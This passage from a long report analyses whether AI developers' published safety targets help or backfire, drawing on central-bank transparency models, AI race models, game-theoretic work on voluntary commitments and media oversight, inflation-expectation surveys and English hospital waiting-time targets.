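The right-hand side is never more than 1/8, which it reaches at r = 0.75, the value in the table. The harm can therefore occur only if the variance of the errors in the public signal is more than eight times that of each private signal. At r = 5/8 or r = 7/8, it must be more than 10⅔ times as large. The harm can't occur if people care at least as much about the facts as about matching each other. Publishing is also better than silence whenever α is greater than β(2r − 1), which is 5 in the table. A public signal at least as precise as each person's private one always meets this condition.

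Svensson argues that central banks easily pass this test, because they spend far more on analysing the economy than any private forecaster. Morris, Shin and Tong replied that his comment was "an important contribution" and had opened a debate about how large the effect is in practice.

To apply the model to AI, suppose people are trying to predict how carefully a developer will act next year. The developer's safety framework is a public signal. Customers, journalists and legislators also have private signals, such as conversations with staff or their own tests. The model fits only if these people also gain by agreeing with one another. A legislator who would rather share a mistake with colleagues than make one alone has a high r, but an engineer choosing a supplier on technical grounds probably has a low one.

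A developer should know its own intentions better than outsiders do, as Morris and Shin, and also Svensson, point out about central banks. This favours publication, but a developer may later have reason to break its promises, so a former employee or an outside auditor may predict its conduct better than its published framework does.

Precision in this model also differs from exact wording. A goal dated 1 January 2027 is exact, but it is an imprecise signal if the developer often misses its dates. Everyone reads the same date, so everyone makes the same mistake. If a developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", readers will interpret the phrase in different ways, and some of their errors will cancel out across the crowd. Morris and Shin show that relying too much on a public signal does more harm when the crowd's average action is what matters, because a shared error does not cancel out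 in the average. A vague target is therefore less useful than an exact one that the developer will meet, but it may do less harm than an exact one that the developer is likely to miss.

People in the model know how imprecise the public signal is, and they still rely on it too much. Real readers may not know how imprecise it is, and could rely on it even more. A developer can reduce this problem by stating its confidence beside each goal, as Anthropic did with its bug bounty goal. It can also wait for better evidence before publishing. Morris and Shin note that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly numbers were making financial markets too volatile. A developer deciding whether to publish early test results for an unfinished model faces the same choice between speed and accuracy.

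Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, confirm for a broader class of models that wanting to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and their combined behaviour more volatile. Morris and Shin find that people who want to differ from each other rely too much on private information instead. That may describe companies competing to be known as the safest supplier.

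Gosselin, Lotz and Wyplosz (2006), in *How Much Information Should Interest Rate-Setting Central Banks Reveal?*, point out that a central bank can't keep all its information private, because its interest rate already reveals some of it. Once they account for this, they find that full openness is best in many cases. An AI developer is in a similar position, since outsiders can observe its releases, prices and hiring even if it publishes no targets.

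Svensson's reply largely does not address one of Morris and Shin's concerns. If private research is costly, people who expect to follow the public signal have less reason to do it. Well-known safety frameworks could discourage outsiders from paying for independent tests, which would make errors in the frameworks harder to find.

### Announcements that change their own truth

In the models discussed so far, an announcement does not change the fact it describes. But a developer's forecast of an accident may lead people to prevent it, and a prediction that all companies will adopt a safeguard may lead them to adopt it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public prediction can still come true after people react to it.

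Farmers who hear a forecast of high wheat prices may plant more wheat and so bring the price down. A forecaster who understands how farmers respond to forecasts can look for a price that will still be right after they have responded. If publishing the prediction P leads to the outcome R(P), the prediction is true when R(P) = P.

Grunberg and Modigliani found that there is a prediction that stays correct after people react to it if the outcome must stay within fixed limits and people's reactions change smoothly with the prediction. When the prediction is a single number, the outcome can't be lower than predicted at the lowest possible prediction, and it can't be higher than predicted at the highest. If the outcome changes without jumps as the prediction rises, the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

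Suppose a developer forecasts the chance of a serious incident next year, and users take fewer precautions when the published figure is low. Suppose also that, as a result, the actual risk is 12 percentage points minus 0.4 times the forecast. If the developer forecasts 5%, the actual risk is 10%. The forecast matches the actual risk only at about 8.6%. The developer can be honest and accurate, but only if it accounts for how users will respond to the forecast.

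An accurate public forecast can be impossible when the reaction to it changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a regulator cuts a risk from 12% to 2% if the public forecast is 10% or more, and otherwise does nothing. Any forecast of 10% or more is then too high, because the risk falls to 2%, and any lower forecast is too low, because the risk stays at 12%. If-then commitments deliberately create abrupt changes of this kind.

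In that example, the developer should still publish the 12% figure. Publishing it will make the forecast wrong by reducing the risk to 2%, but the target isn't self-defeating, because people will be safer. Anyone who judged the developer only by the accuracy of its predictions would count this success as an error.

More than one prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If each of ten companies will adopt a costly safeguard only when it expects at least half the others to, then "everyone will adopt it" and "nobody will" would each come true if the companies believed it. A published industry target could lead them all to adopt the safeguard, but only if each company would rather adopt it when the others do. If a company could win a race by being the only one without the safeguard, predicting that everyone will adopt it would give that company a reason not to.

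### What rivals do with knowledge of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model such a race in "Racing to the Precipice", which first appeared in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and a disaster ruins everyone.

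A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures *enmity*. When e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and when e is close to 0, it hardly minds who wins. A larger μ means skill matters more in the race relative to cutting corners.

The three researchers compare three states of knowledge:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, all n teams choose s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the level of safety.
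- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(ne − e + 1), again up to 1. More capable teams take more care because they can afford to.
- If every team knows all the capabilities, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1.

The last formula follows from the second team's choice. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff is then nearly s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The second team therefore gains by overtaking if es is greater than Δ, so the leader must keep s at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. In a very close race, Δ/e is near zero, so the leader takes almost no precautions.

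For two teams, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster.

| Enmity and importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that more knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. The table supports this when the alternative is that teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own. But real developers have at least some idea of their own capabilities, so the last two columns are the more relevant comparison, and in those columns more knowledge can raise or lower the danger. In the bottom row, where the teams are less hostile, public knowledge makes a disaster less likely because a team with a clear lead knows it has time to be careful.

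This paradox applies directly only to disclosing *capabilities*, but in practice developers often disclose capabilities and safety aims together. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking, it explained which safeguards were needed, but it also showed rivals how far its capabilities had advanced.

The model can be extended to cover a safety promise. Suppose there are two teams with e = 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without a promise, the leader sets its safety at 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader publicly binds itself to full safety, the rival can win with any safety level below 0.8. The rival also wants to avoid a disaster, so it chooses a level just below 0.8. The chance of disaster falls to about 20%, but the leader loses the race.

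The result reverses if there is a third team only 0.1 behind the second. Once the leader has dropped out of contention, the second team can stay ahead of the third only by keeping its safety level down to 0.1. The chance of disaster is then 90%, compared with 80% if the leader had promised nothing. Anthropic's argument that a careful developer's pause can make the world less safe therefore holds in the second example but not in the first. It depends on how closely the remaining companies are competing, not just on whether someone else carries on. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. In both examples, the leader also has a strong reason to avoid making the promise, or to break it later.

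In "Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races", Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager argue that knowledge of capabilities can lower risk as well as raise it, depending on how decisively an advantage settles the race. In "Racing to the Precipice", the team with even a slightly higher score is certain to win, so a team that is just behind gains a great deal from a small cut in safety. If luck also matters, the same cut improves its chances only a little, so it has less reason to take the risk when it learns that the race is close.

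How well either model applies to AI companies depends on what the companies think they would win. A developer that expects the first powerful system to give its maker permanent dominance is in something like the race Armstrong and his colleagues describe. A developer that expects several companies to keep releasing competing products can fall a few months behind and still do well.

### Promises that bring a penalty

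The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues studied voluntary safety commitments in a 2022 paper in *Technology in Society*. They used *evolutionary game theory*, which assumes that people and companies copy whichever behaviour earns the most, so profitable strategies spread over time. In their model, companies compete for a lead in some area of AI, and can move quickly at some risk or more slowly and safely.

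Han and colleagues find that punishing every company that takes risks can leave society worse off. If the danger is small and the technology very useful, punishing all fast developers delays the benefits and prevents little harm.

One model lets companies choose whether to promise to act safely, and penalizes only those that break their promise. Either the other companies or an outside institution can impose the penalty. In the short race studied, combining voluntary promises with penalties leads to good results for society in all the situations considered. Companies can still move fast when safety matters less, but they can't gain other companies' trust with a false promise.

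The result depends on the penalty for breaking the commitment. Without one, a company could sign, benefit from being trusted, and develop its system as quickly as before, and others would copy it. Similarly, whether a company keeps a costly stop rule depends on how much trust it would lose by breaking it.

Penalizing developers for breaking promises also discourages them from making any. A developer that could face legal action over its published framework may prefer to weaken the text or publish none. It needs a reason to commit, such as a matching promise from a rival or access to customers who insist on a commitment. If the only developers that commit are those that already intend to be careful, compliance will be high but the commitment will have little effect on the rest of the industry.

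### When news coverage enforces safety

Customers, like regulators and other companies, can punish a careless developer, by no longer using its products if they learn about the problem. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models an industry with no government oversight, in which users rely on the media to find out which AI products are safe. The paper mentions a real case in which the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI then removed the clauses.

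In the model, each developer chooses to make a safe or an unsafe product. A safe product costs c more to make, and the developer earns b from each user who adopts its product. Users can adopt every product, avoid them all, or follow a media outlet. Careful outlets investigate and are right with probability q, but following them costs the user something. Lazy outlets are free to follow but no more accurate than a coin toss.

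Safe developers gain only from the users who follow careful media, because nobody else treats safe and unsafe products differently. Safety therefore pays if the share of users who follow careful media is greater than

c / [(2q − 1)b]

In one simulated case, c = 0.2, b = 0.4 and reports are right 90% of the time (q = 0.9). At least 62.5% of users must then follow careful reporting for safety to be worthwhile. If the reports were right only 70% of the time, safety would not be worthwhile even if every user followed them.

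Users also have to think the reporting is worth following. If a safe product gives them a payoff of 0.4, an unsafe one gives them −0.8, and following careful media lowers their payoff by 0.05, they do best by following it when about 30–88% of developers are safe. Below that range they do better by avoiding AI, and above it by trusting every developer. If following the media lowers their payoff by 0.15 instead, the range shrinks to about 52–75%.

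The result is a cycle. Careful reporting makes developers behave well, users then stop paying attention, and some developers go back to cutting corners, until users need careful reporting again. This is a version of Morris and Shin's concern that people will neglect their own research when public information seems good enough. A long record of developers meeting their published targets could lead outsiders to check less often, which would make a breach easier to hide.

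The cycle doesn't always start. If half the developers are safe at the outset, the simulation keeps cycling, but if only 45% are, every developer becomes unsafe and nobody uses AI. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points with another set of costs, and 38.6% of them led to this collapse. When they simulated smaller populations in which individuals occasionally change strategy at random, the industry could recover.

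Media outlets can also be lazy for financial reasons. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add regulators to the model and let commentators decide whether to investigate. Investigation guarantees a correct report. A commentator who guesses is wrong with probability p. Correct reports improve a commentator's reputation by g, and wrong ones damage it by d. If a share y of users follow the commentators, then investigating pays when

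y·p·(g + d) > cost of investigating

Suppose everyone follows the commentators, guesses are wrong half the time, and g and d are both 1. Commentators will investigate if investigating costs 0.5, but not if it costs 5. Balabanova and colleagues find that this cost is a key influence on whether developers are safe. In the model, accurate reporting on developers can replace formal regulation. Formal regulation is still necessary if commentators report only on how well regulators do their job.

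Balabanova and colleagues also asked two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, to play the roles of developer, regulator, user and commentator. The commentators usually investigated if the reputational reward was high enough, and developers mostly chose safety when commentators investigated them. This is weak evidence about people or companies, because the models saw a written list of payoffs and played only one round.

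Neither media model includes a published safety target, but a target could make investigating easier if it names actions that a journalist can check. Publishing test records along with the target would make checking easier still.

A more serious obstacle to applying these results to severe AI risks is that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues consider only harm to the person using the product. Someone who uses an AI system to write emails may have little reason to stop even if the same system could help an attacker disable a power grid. News coverage may therefore put more pressure on developers to meet targets on privacy or medical advice than targets on biological weapons, unless governments or large customers act on behalf of everyone else.

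### When a weak floor lowers safety

A developer rarely controls the whole path from an AI model to its final use. A medical software company, for example, may buy access to a general-purpose model and adapt it for hospitals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a minimum safety standard for the company adapting the model can lead the model's original developer to take less care.

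In the simplest model, a general developer raises a product's safety to some level, at a cost equal to the square of that level. A specialist then raises it further, at a cost equal to the square of the improvement. Revenue equals the final level of safety. If the companies split revenue equally, their choices produce the following results.

| Legal minimum | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
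|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a legal minimum, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever the developer provides, so the developer has a reason to contribute. With a minimum of 0.40, the developer can contribute nothing and leave the specialist to reach the minimum alone, which it does because it still makes a small profit. In this example, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, one between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one above 0.5 increases it as long as the specialist can still make a profit.

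Laufer and colleagues' own example uses the 0.49 minimum and lets the companies negotiate how to share revenue. Final safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The drop is small, but they prove that with these kinds of costs there is always some weak minimum that backfires if both companies receive part of the revenue.

Minimums for both companies can solve the problem. In the last row of the table, the product is twice as safe as without any rules, and both companies earn more. A simple agreement would not achieve this, because the specialist would gain by contributing less once the developer had done its part. A binding rule prevents that. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

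These minimums are laws with strict penalties, not voluntary published targets. The backfiring effect would apply to voluntary targets only if the developer could rely on the specialist to meet them. If specialists often missed their targets, a careless developer would risk losing revenue. A specialist's credible but modest promise could therefore do more harm than an unreliable one. The model also assumes that safer products earn more money, but protection against rare disasters may not increase revenue.

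### Which assumptions decide the result

The predictions differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about precision, observability, sanctions and the closeness of the race.

| Assumption | When publication tends to help | When it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the target | It predicts the developer's conduct about as well as outsiders' own information does | It predicts conduct badly, but people follow it because others do |
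| Observability | Accurate reports reach enough people who will act on them | Investigation is expensive, or past success has made people stop checking |
| Sanctions | Breaking the promise costs more than keeping it | Companies can gain trust by promising and then cheat |
| Closeness of the race | The leader has time to spare, or its rivals are not close to each other | News of a small gap encourages everyone to cut corners |

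If a developer states exactly which dangerous ability its model has reached, journalists and auditors can check whether the required safeguards are in place, but rivals can also work out how far behind they are. To limit what rivals learn while still allowing outside checks, the developer can publish its safeguards in detail and give capability results only to an independent body. But when a capability threshold determines which safeguards are required, the published safeguards still indicate what the model can do.

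## What surveys and experiments show about expectations

In the models discussed so far, people have heard what a developer promises and only have to decide whether to believe it. In practice, many people may never hear of a published target, and others may misunderstand it. The best evidence on this comes from inflation targets, which central banks have published for decades. Economists have studied what investors, managers and households know and think about them.

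### Investors and long-run inflation

In *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson used bond prices to test whether investors trust an inflation target. An ordinary government bond pays fixed sums, while an inflation-indexed bond pays more if prices rise. The gap between their interest rates, called *inflation compensation*, is what investors demand for expected inflation and for the risk that actual inflation turns out differently. They calculated it for a single year, from nine to ten years ahead. The effects of today's economic shocks should have faded by then, so if investors trust the target, this month's news shouldn't change the compensation they demand.

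The economists measured the surprise in each statistical release as the difference between the published figure and the median forecast from a few days earlier. For central bank decisions, they used that day's change in short-term interest rates. They then estimated how much each kind of surprise moved long-run inflation compensation.

| Country and period | Inflation target | Days studied | Kinds of news with a clear effect | Share of daily movement explained |
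|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2005 | None | 787 | 5 of 7 | 4% |
| Britain, 1993 to April 1997 | Yes, but a minister set interest rates | 237 | 4 of 7 | 21% |
| Britain, July 1998 to 2005 | Yes, with an independent central bank | 480 | 1 of 7 | 3% |
| Sweden, 1996–2005 | Yes | 514 | 0 of 8 | 1% |

In the United States, a typical surprise in core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, moved the long-run figure by about 0.015 percentage points. That is small, but announcements arrive every week and their effects add up.

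Britain's experience is the most useful for judging published promises. The government announced an inflation target of 2.5% in October 1992, and long-run inflation compensation did not noticeably fall. In May 1997 it unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates independently, and compensation fell by 0.75 percentage points that day. Investors kept reacting to news both in Britain before 1997, which had a target but no independent central bank, and in the United States, which had an independent central bank but no numerical target.

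An unpopular action could also persuade investors. In September 1994 the British finance minister raised interest rates before inflation had become a problem. Long-term interest rates fell, and Gürkaynak and colleagues quote *The Economist*'s explanation that the government had gained credibility by taking an unpopular step.

Investors also took into account how the target was measured. In December 2003 Britain cut its stated inflation target from 2.5% to 2%, but switched to a price index that had usually shown inflation almost a full point lower. This effectively raised the target by a little less than half a point, and long-run inflation compensation rose by about 0.4 points.

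This evidence has weaknesses. For Britain after 1997, the test of whether all the kinds of news together had no effect gave a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. News also explained almost as little of the daily movement in inflation compensation in the United States as in Britain. The two countries differed more clearly in the direction of the effects. Good economic news and high inflation figures raised compensation in the United States, while the one clear effect in Britain went the opposite way. Three countries are also a small sample. Gürkaynak and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found at best weak signs that targets affect inflation itself, because all the major industrial countries brought inflation down in the early to mid 1990s.

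An AI developer publishing a capability threshold resembles the British government announcing an inflation target in 1992. Giving an outside body real power over releases is closer to the government's 1997 decision to let the Bank of England set interest rates. The British record suggests that attentive observers would respond more to giving an outside body this power than to a published threshold.

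### Managers who had never learned the number

New Zealand pioneered inflation targeting in 1989. *Inflation Targeting Does Not Anchor Inflation Expectations* (Kumar, Afrouzi and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of managers' inflation expectations there. The first round began in September 2013 and covered 3,153 firms. Some of these firms took part in four later rounds, the last of which covered only 50 firms in August 2015.

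The central bank was aiming for inflation between 1% and 3%, and the latest figures at the time of the survey were between 1% and 1.6%. Professional forecasters expected about 2% over the following year. Managers expected an average of 4.3% to 5.9%, depending on the survey round, and were further off than households.

Economists don't agree on one definition of anchored expectations, so Kumar and colleagues tested five signs of them.

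| Sign of anchored expectations | What the managers reported |
|---|---|
| The average forecast is close to the target | 3.4% a year over the next five to ten years, when the target's midpoint was 2% |
| People agree with one another | About 20% forecast 2% over that period, 20% forecast 5%, and another 20% between 5% and 10% |
| People are confident in their forecasts | The typical manager's own range of likely outcomes had a standard deviation of 2 points |
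| People rarely change their forecasts by much | Changes of 5 points or more in one-year forecasts were common |
| Long-run forecasts don't follow short-run ones | A manager who expected 1 point more inflation next year expected 0.7 points more in the long run, when 0.1 to 0.2 would be normal |

In the last round, 49 of the 50 managers thought the central bank could control inflation over five to ten years, so distrust doesn't explain these results. But when an earlier round asked what rate the bank was aiming for, only 12% answered 2%. Another 25% gave the top or bottom of the target range, and about half gave 5% or more. Only 31% picked low and stable inflation as the bank's main objective from a list of five. When asked who the bank's governor was, more managers chose the previous one, who had left over two years earlier, than the current one.

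Managers generally expected the bank to hit whatever target they thought it had. Of those who correctly said the target was 2%, 89% expected long-run inflation between 1% and 3%. Those who wrongly thought it was 3% or 4% expected, on average, inflation at the rate they had named.

Managers who knew the target may also follow the economy more closely, which could explain their better forecasts. An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers tested the effect of learning the target. When they told managers the target, the managers moved their forecasts significantly towards it, especially if they had been very uncertain before.

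Kumar and colleagues report that Svensson, commenting on their study, noted that the central bank's own survey had long shown expectations only slightly above actual inflation. They answer that this survey is small and mostly covers very large firms. In mid-2015 it had 114 respondents, 91 of them from financial and business services, and some were professional economists. Both findings can be right, because the central bank's survey covered people who had reason to follow the bank, while the new one covered a much broader group of employers.

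Inflation in New Zealand was nonetheless low and stable. Good outcomes can therefore occur even when most of the public has never learned the target, perhaps because the target disciplines the institution that set it. Anthropic hoped its policy would work the same way, as a "forcing function" inside the company, which doesn't require a wide audience.

### A new strategy that few Americans noticed

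In August 2020 the US Federal Reserve announced a more complicated target of inflation that *averaged* 2% over time. After a period below 2%, it would probably aim for moderately more than 2% for a while. In theory, this should make people expect higher inflation after a slump, which gives them a reason to spend sooner and so helps the economy recover.

*Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, 2021) uses a daily online survey of American consumers that the researchers were already running. Because press reports had suggested that an announcement was coming, they added questions the day before the speech and surveyed more people. They aimed for 1,000 respondents that day, 1,000 on the day of the speech and 1,500 the day after, followed by smaller samples until 1 September.

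The share of people who had heard any news about the Federal Reserve or its policy rose from 24% the day before the speech to a peak of 33% the day after, and then fell. Fewer than half of those who had heard news after the speech said the news was about a new strategy. Those who had heard news were no more likely to identify the strategy correctly than people questioned before the speech, and their economic expectations were practically the same.

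When the researchers asked again a year later, 30% of respondents correctly identified the new strategy, up from 23% just after the announcement, but a larger share still thought the Federal Reserve was following the old one. Those who answered correctly did not expect inflation to behave as the new strategy implied.

Coibion and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment to find out whether the problem was only one of reaching people. Some respondents read an explanation of the new strategy, others read one of the old strategy, and a control group read neither. Both explanations lowered respondents' medium-term inflation expectations, with no meaningful difference between them.

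People in the experiment responded to being told about a target, but not to the rule for how it would change with circumstances. Safety frameworks depend heavily on such rules, in the form of if-then commitments and escape clauses. If the American result also applies to AI safety, the public may learn that a company "has a safety policy" without noticing the conditions that determine what the policy requires. Developers could help by stating in one sentence what they will do, and when, before listing the exceptions.

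Both explanations also made people expect slower growth in the economy and in their own income, but Coibion and colleagues' results don't show why. A short text about an official goal may change people's mood as well as inform them, and a safety pledge could similarly remind readers of dangers they hadn't been thinking about.

### Why traders and households respond differently

The bond-market study and the two surveys measured different things. A bond's price depends on the people who trade it, and a large, well-informed fund can move it more than thousands of inattentive people can. In a household survey, everyone counts equally. A target can therefore strongly affect market prices even when most people know nothing about it.

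Traders also gain more from being attentive, since errors about future inflation cost them money. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern among managers. Managers whose firms had more competitors made smaller errors about the target, while those whose firms sold more abroad made larger ones. Managers who put the target at 2% would pay an average of $202 a year for professional inflation forecasts, about twice as much as those who put it at 10% or more.

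People who don't follow the central bank rely on what they see for themselves. Almost 90% of managers said their own shopping was a very or extremely important source of information about inflation, and 76% said the same of petrol prices. People may likewise judge an AI company's safety by how its chatbot responds to them or by the latest accident in the news, though both are weak evidence of whether the company would delay a dangerous model.

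Rival developers, investors and large customers are more like bond traders, because a wrong guess about a developer's plans could cost them a lot. Their reactions also matter most in the race models. Morris and Shin's worry that people rely too much on a public signal applies mainly to these groups too, because people who haven't heard of a document can't rely on it too much.

Even experts who pay attention to an announcement may not respond as intended. The Federal Reserve's new strategy should have persuaded investors that interest rates would stay low for longer, but Coibion and colleagues report that several market measures of interest rates rose.

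Reputational pressure on developers to keep their safety promises also depends on this smaller audience. If the attentive groups mostly want faster releases, breaking a promise may do a developer little harm, even if most of the public would disapprove.

### Voluntary standards and the demand for law

A voluntary standard can also change how much regulation people want. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in experiments with American voters, activists and government officials. They varied what participants learned about companies' voluntary programmes to reduce environmental harm, then measured support for government regulation.

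Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Officials reacted in the same direction as voters, which suggests that a voluntary promise can influence the people who write or enforce rules even if most voters never hear of it.

Dana and Nadler reached a different result in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. They considered that a company's action might make people see less need for a law, because companies seemed to be handling the problem already, or might draw attention to a problem that needs one. In two studies, they found that announced changes in corporate practice can increase support for laws that require the same practice, although the effect depended on people's political orientation.

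The two results may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of law. A company that adopts a practice shows that it is feasible, which makes it easier to support a law requiring everyone to do the same. But adopting it may also make the problem look less urgent, which weakens the case for a law that goes further. This explanation is unconfirmed, because no experiment has yet tested both kinds of law against the same voluntary standard.

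Published safety frameworks may make it easier to pass laws that require every developer to have one, and harder to pass laws that demand much more. Joint pledges, such as the commitments that sixteen companies signed in Seoul, may reduce demand for strict laws more than a single company's policy would. That reduction would be a loss if the risk requires strict laws, but not if those laws would be too burdensome. Dana and Nadler note that self-regulation can be cheaper than public regulation, but that its benefits depend on companies making a genuine effort.

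People may respond differently to AI safety targets than to environmental standards. They have long experience of polluted air and water, and a company can often show that its emissions have fallen. Most people lack a comparable sense of what counts as a safe AI model, so they might find a developer's reassurance more persuasive, or might not know what to make of it.

### An experiment on safety targets themselves

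No published experiment appears to have tested how an AI developer's safety target, the outside checks on it, or the developer's record of keeping to it affects what people expect the developer to do. Without such an experiment, the evidence from inflation and environmental policy can suggest which effects to look for, but not how large they would be.

Opinion polls on whether people trust AI companies to regulate themselves don't show how published safety targets affect expectations. A person who answers "no" may have read a company's framework and found it weak, may never have heard of it, or may distrust all large companies. General trust can also differ widely from specific knowledge. In the New Zealand survey, almost all the managers in the last round trusted the central bank's power over inflation, but few in the earlier round knew its target. A fall in trust after an event such as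 Anthropic's 2026 policy change wouldn't prove that the event caused it, because polls have no comparison group that didn't hear the news.

A direct test could describe the same fictional developer to everyone and randomly assign people to one of six groups.

| What the group reads | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Only a description of the company and its model | The starting point for the other groups |
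| A general statement that the company takes safety seriously | Whether vague reassurance changes expectations |
| A promise to delay release if the model reaches a named dangerous ability | Whether a precise target does more than a vague one |
| The same promise, with an outside auditor who can block release | Whether enforcement matters more than the promise |
| The same promise, with an exception if a rival releases a similar model | Whether people notice an escape clause |
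| The same promise, and news that the company broke a similar one last year | How much a broken promise costs |

The main question should be about what the company will do. For example, researchers could ask people how likely the company is to delay its release by at least a month if the model reaches the dangerous ability, and measure both the average answer and how much people disagree. They could then tell everyone that a rival is about to release a similar model, and ask again. If the promise anchors expectations, people who have read it should change their answers less than people who haven't, and should still expect a delay.

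The experiment should also test whether people remember and understand the promise, and whether they support a law requiring the same measure and a law requiring a stricter one. Asking about both laws would test the possible explanation for the conflicting environmental results. A follow-up some months later would show whether any effect lasts.

The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of its six groups, or some 9,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups. For a difference of 10 points, it would need only about 390 people per group. Both figures assume that about half the people in one group expect a delay and that the test uses the usual 5% significance level.

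Researchers should run the same test with corporate customers, legislative staff, investors and people who work at AI companies, as Malhotra and colleagues did with activists and officials. A sample of the general public would not be enough, because the groups most likely to act on a target are small and unusual. Samples from these groups would be smaller, so researchers could detect only large effects.

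The bond-market study also suggests a test with real companies. Each week, researchers could ask a panel of forecasters how likely a developer is to keep a particular promise if the promise's condition arises in the next two years, and pay them for accuracy. They could then check whether the forecasts move when a rival releases a model, when the developer raises money, or when it gives an outsider the power to enforce the promise. The researchers could score only the forecasts whose conditions arose, but they would still see what makes informed observers change their minds.

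## What published targets did in hospitals and climate policy

Surveys can show what people expect after an organisation publishes a target, but not whether the organisation meets it. Researchers have checked this for English hospitals and for large companies with emissions targets. The government imposed the hospital targets and punished managers who missed them. Waiting times fell, but some hospitals manipulated their figures. The companies chose their own emissions targets, and nearly a third of them stopped reporting on a target they hadn't met.

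### Waiting times in England and Scotland

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) treats patients for free, but they have often waited a long time for non-emergency care. The average wait for a hip replacement in England in 2000 was 244 days, according to OHE (2016), a health economics research body. That year the government announced a maximum wait for hospital admission, which would fall in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to 6 months in December 2005.

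Officials monitored waiting times every month and published the results. They also gave each hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals, an annual rating of zero to three stars. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", managers of poorly performing trusts could lose their jobs, while successful trusts gained more freedom from central control.

Scotland largely shared England's health policy until 1999, when it gained control of its own. It kept an older promise that nobody would wait more than 12 months, but it didn't publish waiting times for individual hospitals or penalise managers for long waits. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the new system. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts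 the change in waits in Scotland from the change in England over the same period. It works only if waits in the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, and they found no significant difference in trends before 1999.

The share of people on the English list who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points relative to Scotland, depending on the data used. A 6-point fall was about 20% of the 1997 level. The share waiting more than nine months fell by about 35%, and the share waiting more than a year by about 60%.

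The same group then studied how long patients had waited before entering hospital. The table shows the estimates, in days, from *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), with the two countries' shared trend removed.

| Length of wait | Change in Scotland | Change in England | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | −2 | −1 | +1 (not significant) |
| 75th percentile | 0 | −11 | −11 |
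| 90th percentile | +48 | −7 | −55 |
| Mean | +12 | −1 | −13 |

Most of the 55-day improvement at the 90th percentile comes from waits growing longer in Scotland, so the result depends on whether English waits would also have grown without the English system. They probably would have, because Wales and Northern Ireland, which also lacked that system, saw trends similar to Scotland's. English hospitals also admitted 11% more non-emergency patients relative to Scotland, so they didn't shorten waits simply by treating fewer people.

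England introduced stricter targets, sanctions and closer scrutiny of each hospital together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Ambulance response times offer some evidence about those separate effects. According to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), ambulance services had had a target since 1996 of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some still managed only 40% in 1999–2000. Once the target counted heavily towards their star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

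Scotland's record shows that figures can mislead even without sanctions. Its published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than 12 months, but they left out patients with certain codes, such as those who had turned down an appointment or whose cases doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 these codes covered about 28% of the people waiting. Whether or not anyone meant to hide long waits, Propper and colleagues found that Scotland would have missed its target under England's rules for counting patients.

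### How hospitals gamed the targets

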